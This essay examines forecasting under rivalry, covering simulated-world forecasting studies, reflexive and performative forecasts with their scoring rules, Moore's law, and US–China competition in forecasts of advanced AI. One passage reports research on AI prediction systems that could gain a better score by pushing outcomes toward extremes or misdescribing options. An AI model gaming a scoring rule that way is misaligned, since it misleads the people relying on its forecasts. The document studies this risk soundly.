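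Participants studied a record of events in a simulated world, then predicted what would have happened if one thing had been different. The organisers could rerun the simulation with that change and score the answers. One team used the strategy game *Civilization V*, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Tetlock about the work in 2019. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes a five-stage procedure that another team adapted to five sets of problems.

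IARPA reports that hundreds of people took part and that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Scoblic and colleagues write that research in simulated worlds has supported an earlier finding that top forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail about one competition, in which teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about simulated games. Averaging in each member's earlier estimates, rather than using only the final ones, improved the team's error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about the factual outcome made it worse by 0.0019, and giving more weight to those whose teammates had confidence in them made it worse still.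 These differences are tiny and don't show how accurate the teams were overall, but they give some reason to doubt that the person who knows best what happened is also the best judge of what would have happened.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to AI forecasters in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a larger study than the earlier one with the same title. They gave 24 AI models a written report on a game between five civilisations in *FreeCiv*, a free relative of *Civilization*. They replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from the same point to find the true probabilities. When they told the models about a later event that made a real difference, such as the start of a war, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts got no better. No model beat a simple rule that ignored the news and used the average from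 other games.

The models did better on a question about cause. In a simulated epidemic, all 23 models that answered enough questions beat a forecasting rule that ignored a vaccination campaign. But the report gave them the rules of the disease, and nobody has such rules for an arms race. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest available reasoning settings, so the models might have forecast better with more reasoning.

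FreeCiv includes scientific discovery, so it is one of the few places where forecasts of technology dates under rivalry could be tested. Some 74 of the study's questions asked whether a civilisation would discover a named technology by a certain turn, but Lee and colleagues don't score them separately. Only one of the 400 questions that followed a revealed event was about a technology date. To test the effect of rivalry directly, one could copy a saved game, remove a civilisation's strongest rival from the copy, replay each version a thousand times, and compare when the civilisation discovers the same technology. But the computer players follow fixed rules, so the game would first need players who can fear a rival even when none exists.

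## What happens when a forecast changes the race it describes?

A forecast of when a technology will arrive can change the date if the people building it believe the forecast. The MAUD report's optimism that a bomb could be built during the war helped to produce one. Heisenberg forecast that Germany couldn't build one in time, and his government never tested that forecast, though it would probably have come true anyway.

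A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. In a race, a forecast of an early date can speed up the work, because each rival expects the others to finish soon and hurries to keep up. The same forecast can also turn out wrong if governments become alarmed and agree to slow down.

### Can a public forecast still be right?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a published forecast can make it wrong. If the forecaster adjusts for those reactions, people react to the new forecast too, and so on without end.

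To see why this needn't be fatal, suppose a technology arrives in 8 + 0.4*f* years when the public forecast is *f* years. Each year taken off the forecast brings the technology forward by about five months. A forecast of 20 years produces the technology in 16. Revising the forecast to 16 makes it 14.4, and revising again makes it 13.8. The error shrinks by 60% each time, and the forecasts settle at about 13.3 years. The forecaster can also find this number directly, by looking for a forecast that equals its own result:

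f = 8 + 0.4f, so f = 8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 13.3

Forecasters do better to make these revisions before they publish, because rivals who have already sped up in response to a published forecast may not slow down when a later one corrects it.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, proved that under fairly general conditions there is a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices and Simon studied election polls, but the idea also works for dates. Suppose the technology must arrive between 0 and 50 years from now. A forecast of 0 can't be too late, and a forecast of 50 can't be too early. If we raise the forecast gradually from 0 to 50, and the arrival date changes in response but never jumps, the two must be equal at some point. For forecasts of several quantities at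 once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

The theorem requires that the outcome stay within limits and that the reaction be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find the correct forecast, the forecaster must also know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Suppose rivals in our example already expected 20 years and move only halfway towards the published forecast. The technology then arrives in 12 + 0.2*f* years, and the correct forecast is 15 years instead of 13.3.

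### When the reaction is strong or goes the other way

The next table compares four reactions that all have the same correct forecast, 13.3 years. In each case the forecaster starts close, at 14 years, and keeps revising.

| Years until arrival | What an earlier forecast does | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 0.4*f* | Speeds up the race a little | 14, 13.6, 13.4, 13.4 |
| 1.6*f* − 8 | Speeds up the race a lot | 14, 14.4, 15.0, 16.1 |
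| 20 − 0.5*f* | Prompts some restraint | 14, 13.0, 13.5, 13.3 |
| 30 − 1.25*f* | Prompts a lot of restraint | 14, 12.5, 14.4, 12.0 |

When the reaction is stronger than one for one, revising makes the forecast worse. In the second row, the forecast moves steadily further from the correct one, and in the fourth it alternates between too early and too late, with growing errors. A correct forecast still exists in both cases. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the theorem depended on the revisions converging, which Grunberg and Modigliani called a tempting mistake in their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965).

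A strong reaction can also make several forecasts correct. Suppose that in the second row the technology takes at least 4 years and at most 30, whatever anyone does. Forecasts of 4, 13.3 and 30 years are then all correct if rivals believe them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct, because worried readers withdraw their money. In such cases, even someone who knew everything about the technology and its builders couldn't work out a single date.

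Some reactions to forecasts are abrupt. Suppose governments respond to any forecast under 15 years by signing a treaty that delays the technology to 25 years. Otherwise they do nothing, and it arrives in 10. No single forecast is then correct. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think the 1954 result rarely applies because real social reactions aren't smooth. That is a serious objection for arms races, since governments either fund a crash programme or don't. But forecasters seldom know exactly which forecast would prompt a government to act, and because of that uncertainty, the arrival date they should expect changes smoothly with the forecast. Jordan (1980) found a different limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. Even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class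 of data.

Computer scientists returned to the problem because companies now use predictions about people to make decisions about them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem its modern form in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which distinguishes two kinds of good forecast. A stable forecast is the best one for the world it creates. An optimal forecast has the smallest error when we judge each forecast in the world it would create.

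Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters who randomise can be right on average even when outcomes jump in response to a forecast. In the treaty example, a forecaster could say "just under 15 years" a third of the time and "15 years" the rest of the time. The average outcome would be 15 years, although each forecast would be wrong by 5 or 10 years. Perdomo acknowledges that forecasts that are right on average can still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also relies on many repeated forecasts to learn how people react, but a technology arrives for the first time only once.

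### Did Moore's law set the pace of the chip industry?

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that set the pace of a technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the popular press later made it 18 months. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, measured memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling about every 26 months. Over twenty years, doubling annually would multiply the number of components by about a million, compared with about 600 at the rate Mollick found.

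Chip makers had a good reason to agree on a pace. A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many other firms, and a chip maker that is ready two years before its suppliers gains little. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes the historian David Brock's view that the industry in effect "legislated" the law as a way to coordinate. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, adds that Moore and his associates promoted the law for Intel's benefit, because Intel needed other companies to develop equipment on time. They also set up national and international roadmaps that set targets and dates for the industry. Moore came to see the law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry", as van Gerven quotes him in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

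But the law's accuracy isn't good evidence of its influence. Mollick shows that some of the accuracy came from elsewhere:

- Moore had inside knowledge. The last data point in his 1965 article was a product that his employer had not yet released.
- His 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he had left out those that fell well short of what was technically possible.
- People attached the name to the 26-month pace after the industry had already reached it.

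The first forecast can't have had much influence, either. Moore recalled of his 1975 revision, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." He expected a new kind of memory chip to keep annual doubling going for several more years, but the chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once.

Mollick thinks Japanese competition did much to maintain the later pace. Almost every American manufacturer ran into delays with the 64-kilobit generation of memory chips. When the industry was mostly American, such delays would have postponed the whole generation. But Japanese firms released their chips on schedule, almost two years before most of the Americans, and by 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market. So a firm that kept to Moore's law may have been following a forecast, or it may have feared a real rival.

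The writer Kevin Kelly suggests a third explanation, that the pace depends on the materials themselves and people could do little to change it. Studying a similar industry with strong competition but no famous forecast would help separate these explanations. Records of firms moving their deadlines because of the roadmaps would also help, since they would show influence whether or not the forecast was accurate. The pace became much steadier after the late 1970s, but at about the same time the law became famous, manufacturers standardised their methods and Japanese firms entered the market. Moore's law probably helped suppliers coordinate their work, though nobody can say how many months earlier any chip arrived because of it.

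### How to score a forecast that alters the outcome

Ordinary scoring can reward a forecaster for pushing the world towards an extreme. Suppose the question is whether a technology will arrive within ten years, and a public forecast of *p* makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The only correct forecast is 50%. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster can expect the following:

| Public forecast | Resulting chance of arrival | Expected Brier score |
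|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The honest forecast, 50%, gets the worst expected score of any. A forecaster who announces that the technology is certain to arrive helps start a race, which makes the outcome easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* would call the 50% forecast stable, because it matches the odds that result from announcing it, and would call 0% and 100% optimal, because they get the best expected score. A forecast can therefore be stable or optimal without being worth having.

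Oesterheld and colleagues, who worry about AI systems trained to make predictions, prove that every scoring rule that normally rewards honest forecasts most can fail in this way. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to the honest one as they like, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They show that no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes, such as which of several decades an event will happen in.

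A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, cases may fall and the forecast will look wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each response, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures under different levels of pollution. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be correct whatever the government does.

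This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and if no hidden cause affects both the response and the outcome. Races tend to break the second condition, because rivals are more likely to race when a technology looks close. Publishing can therefore make a conditional forecast wrong too. In the earlier example, if an alarming forecast set off a race no matter how distant the technology was, the chance of arrival given a race would fall from 70% to 55%.

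Even when both conditions hold, a forecaster may misdescribe one option to steer the government towards the option whose result is easiest to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete. If each forecaster's reward is its own score minus a competitor's, it gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because the competitor's score rises too.

A simpler precaution is to seal forecasts until the question is settled, then score them in the usual way. Some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only the near future, before new policies could have much effect. Forecasters of a technology could similarly predict only its next few technical steps.

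### Should forecasters publish?

In the first example, suppose that without a public forecast rivals would expect the technology in 20 years, so it would arrive in 16. Publishing the correct forecast makes it arrive in 13.3 years, 2.7 years sooner, but gives everyone an accurate date from the start. If inspectors, regulators or diplomats would otherwise have believed the 20-year estimate and started preparing in year ten, they would have had only six years before the technology arrived. If they already had a good private estimate, publishing would mostly speed up the race.

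A forecaster who wanted more time might be tempted to publish a forecast of 20 years, knowing it was false. That would preserve the 2.7 years, but the technology would arrive four years earlier than predicted, so rivals would have less reason to believe the next forecast. It would also mislead the people who needed to prepare.

Secrecy has its own risks, because officials keep making forecasts that outsiders can't check. Few people could question Compton's 1942 warning about German bombs, for example. But public alarm about the missile gap probably enlarged the American missile force before anyone had checked the numbers.

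The case for publishing a forecast is strongest when it would help people prepare and rivals already know most of what it contains, and weakest when its main news is that something is easier than everyone thought. Publishing separate dates with and without a race would at least show readers that the early date depends partly on what they do. But readers may drop the conditions. When Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted Moore's graph in 1977, he left out the explanation that it covered only the most complex chips, and his version became the famous one.

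## How far does this apply to forecasts of advanced AI?

The most prominent forecasts of advanced AI assume that nobody slows development on purpose. Their dates depend on that assumption, and readers have to judge for themselves how likely it is to hold.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave the superhuman researcher only even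 odds of arriving before 2029.

Their main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

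The forecasters used several methods to estimate the date of advanced AI, mostly extending recent trends in how good AI is at research and how much of the work it does. None of these methods includes rivalry as a separate variable. Rivalry affects the estimates only through the trends, because companies that didn't fear rivals might spend less and work more slowly.

### Where rivalry would enter the models

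A simpler model from August makes this easy to see. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They measure how many times faster AI makes the engineers, subtract one, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling every five months. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

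log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If weaker competition lengthened the doubling time to ten months, the date would move to early 2030. The formula doesn't include the causes of the five-month doubling time, so it can't be used to work out how much of the speed comes from racing.

The three authors' overall forecasts combined this approach with others:

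| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Even odds by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, yet disagreement about the technology alone left their medians up to 26 months apart.

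The group had only just settled on that assumption. According to an appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, earlier forecasts had been unclear about it. The supporting documents implied that the authors had allowed for slowdowns, but some authors had assumed there would be none. The group decided that a full-speed forecast was more informative than one that included a guess at the chance of every possible slowdown.

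That seems right, but readers can easily mistake the result for a forecast that already accounts for a possible slowdown. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of AI that outperforms experts before 2028 if development continues at full speed, but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown in 2027 that would cut it to 10%, should put the overall chance at 42%.

Even at "full speed", the pace of AI development depends on investors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On the existing trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay it to around 2035, without a treaty or any change in how much countries fear each other.

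The group's earlier scenario offers a rough test of how much a Chinese crash programme affects the pace of American AI development. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power. According to the August update, this had not happened, yet AI had progressed at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. American companies evidently didn't need a real Chinese crash programme to keep up most of that pace, though they may still have feared one.

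### Forecasts that assume a slowdown

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate the effect of limiting AI companies, from January 2027, to using no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. The rest would go to customers, safety research and other uses. In their example of a company without a limit, the share is 64%, so the cap would cut the main input by about three quarters. Yet they roughly estimate that it would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year, which is less than the disagreement among the August forecasters.

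*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes a more general rule, in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Under this rule, a horizon that had been doubling every six months would double every twelve. Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the rule predicts. But this evidence compares larger and smaller models, so it can't show how quickly researchers would find better algorithms if they had less computing power for experiments.

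The largest delay appears in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen as hoping to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The ten-year delay is therefore the plan's goal. It doesn't show how long AI would take if the two countries merely stopped fearing each other, since a company with no Chinese rival could still work at full speed.

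Chinese companies have been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for this. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

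This is closer to a causal claim than most forecasts about races, because an outside decision would remove the chips and it's clear how that would slow the work. But it is only a company's expectation about its own releases, and people close to Moonshot might have reasons to overstate or understate the damage. The August update put the best Chinese models about four months behind American ones on one index, but warned that the true gap might be larger. If we take the company's expectation at face value and apply it to every leading Chinese laboratory, Chinese progress would halve. If American progress didn't change, the gap would then be about ten months a year later.

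The first superhuman AI might arrive at about the same time, because the companies most likely to build it would keep their chips. A larger lead could make Americans more willing to slow down, but it could also convince the Chinese government that it needed a crash programme after all.

### Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

Belfield wrote *Are you really in a race?* partly as a warning about this rivalry. He feared that well-meaning AI researchers would come to believe in an "AGI gap", as others had believed in a missile gap, and would back a sprint against a Chinese project that might not exist. He advised them to check that the race was real, to be careful when people insist on secrecy, and not to give up their influence as experts.

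American politicians were already talking about such a sprint. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI in 2024. They think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race.

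Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article drawing on research with the AI policy scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the most detailed case for this view. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about getting AI into ordinary industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. One state planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests that it sees AI as a technology to spread through the economy rather than a weapon to get before other countries do.

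The leaders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money to spend on it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The article also shows why some Americans might exaggerate the threat. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. The Air Force similarly stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet bombers.

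But an interested party can still be right. The case against a race relies partly on China's low spending, which could mean that China doesn't want to race or that it can't get the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If American export controls are the main obstacle, we can't infer much from China's current spending about what it would do without them. Published plans could also leave out a secret project. The absence of a move to centralise computing power is better evidence against a race, because taking chips away from the country's largest companies would be hard to hide.

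China is a more real rival in AI than Germany was in the race for the atomic bomb in 1942. Chinese companies release working models a few months behind the American ones, and anyone can test them. But nobody has shown that the Chinese state has a programme to reach superintelligence first. The Soviet missile programme of the late 1950s is a closer parallel, because the Soviets had a working missile but built far fewer than the Americans feared.

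Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap, but photographs of a data centre would show only its size, not whether the chips inside were training a superhuman researcher or answering customers' questions.

The United States and China have started to discuss AI, but not how fast to build it. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that the United States announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December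 2026). This is some evidence that both leaders see a shared danger, but a country could make all of these statements and still race.

### Would AI come later without the rivalry?

Removing the fear between states would probably delay AI less than it would have delayed the bomb, because AI has paying customers. In 2022 Belfield suggested that a mistaken sprint might cost about $84 billion a year, or 0.4% of American GDP, which was the Manhattan Project's peak share. American companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres without a government crash programme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also still compete with one another if every Chinese laboratory closed.

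A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each technology has some yearly chance of arriving from ordinary civilian work, and rivalry between states adds to it:

| | Yearly chance from civilian work | Added by state rivalry | Chance within five years with rivalry | Chance within five years without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the bomb | 2% | 20 points | 71% | 10% |
| Like AI | 20% | 5 points | 76% | 67% |

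These inputs are invented, and the 5 points for AI may be too low. Rivalry can bring a date forward by increasing funding for the work, but also by stopping governments from slowing it down. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on AI policy. The atomic bomb faced no comparable public campaign for regulation, since the public didn't know about it. For AI, the argument that China will win may matter more than any money the government spends because of China.

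Rivals in AI also copy a lot from one another. They can read each other's papers, download open-weight models, steal secrets, or train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. People disagree about how much distillation helps. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), one American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

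*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The Soviet bomb project also copied American work, but spies couldn't supply it with uranium. Stolen AI similarly needs computing power, though a trained model is much closer to a finished product than a sketch of a bomb is.

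Boaz Barak notes in the Windows on Theory essay that physicists could estimate a bomb's critical mass with pen and paper, but nobody can calculate what the next AI model will be able to do that way. This makes AI harder to forecast, with or without a race. Barak also expects pauses to make little difference in the long run, because AI will get cheaper to build and several developers will then reach the same level at about the same time. That may be true over decades, but it isn't a reason to doubt that a cap could delay AI by a year.

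Rushing can also cause delays. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace would have avoided most of these setbacks, the race has sped up AI development by less than one would expect from the developers' hours and spending.

### How beliefs about China affect the pace

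AI leaders and forecasters now argue openly about whether to "pace the frontier", or hold AI research below its maximum speed. Much of the argument is about China. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland would pause now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would restart development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

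Under Lifland's plan, the date of advanced AI depends directly on what Americans conclude about China. Amodei's position depends less on that conclusion, because he also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. Both men are describing what people should do, which is weaker evidence than a company changing what it spends.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows how such a belief could decide whether a country builds superintelligence. In one example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, with consequences as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead. If it had put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, it would have waited, even with the same technology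 and the same fear of losing control.

Katzke and Futerman argue that two states in this position face a trust dilemma: each prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other state races. Holding back is then better when:

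10(1 − q) > 2(1 − q) + q, so q < 8 ÷ 9

A state with these payoffs should race only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will. But a payoff of 0 for being left behind is mild for a contest over military dominance. If we change it to −20, a 28% chance that the rival will race is enough to justify racing. People who agree that this is a trust dilemma can therefore still disagree about whether to race if they differ on how bad losing would be.

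Trust also depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but Larsen and Dean, in their plan for auditing computing power, find it hard to define which work makes AI more capable and list many borderline cases. They have this difficulty even though their auditors would see a company's own records, and an inspector from a rival state would probably see less.

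Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without trusting China. Its lead in research is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore use up its lead working on safety and security, then pull ahead again. This works only while export controls hold and China doesn't pool its chips in one project. If Parrack is right, Americans could believe that China is racing and still choose a later date for advanced AI.
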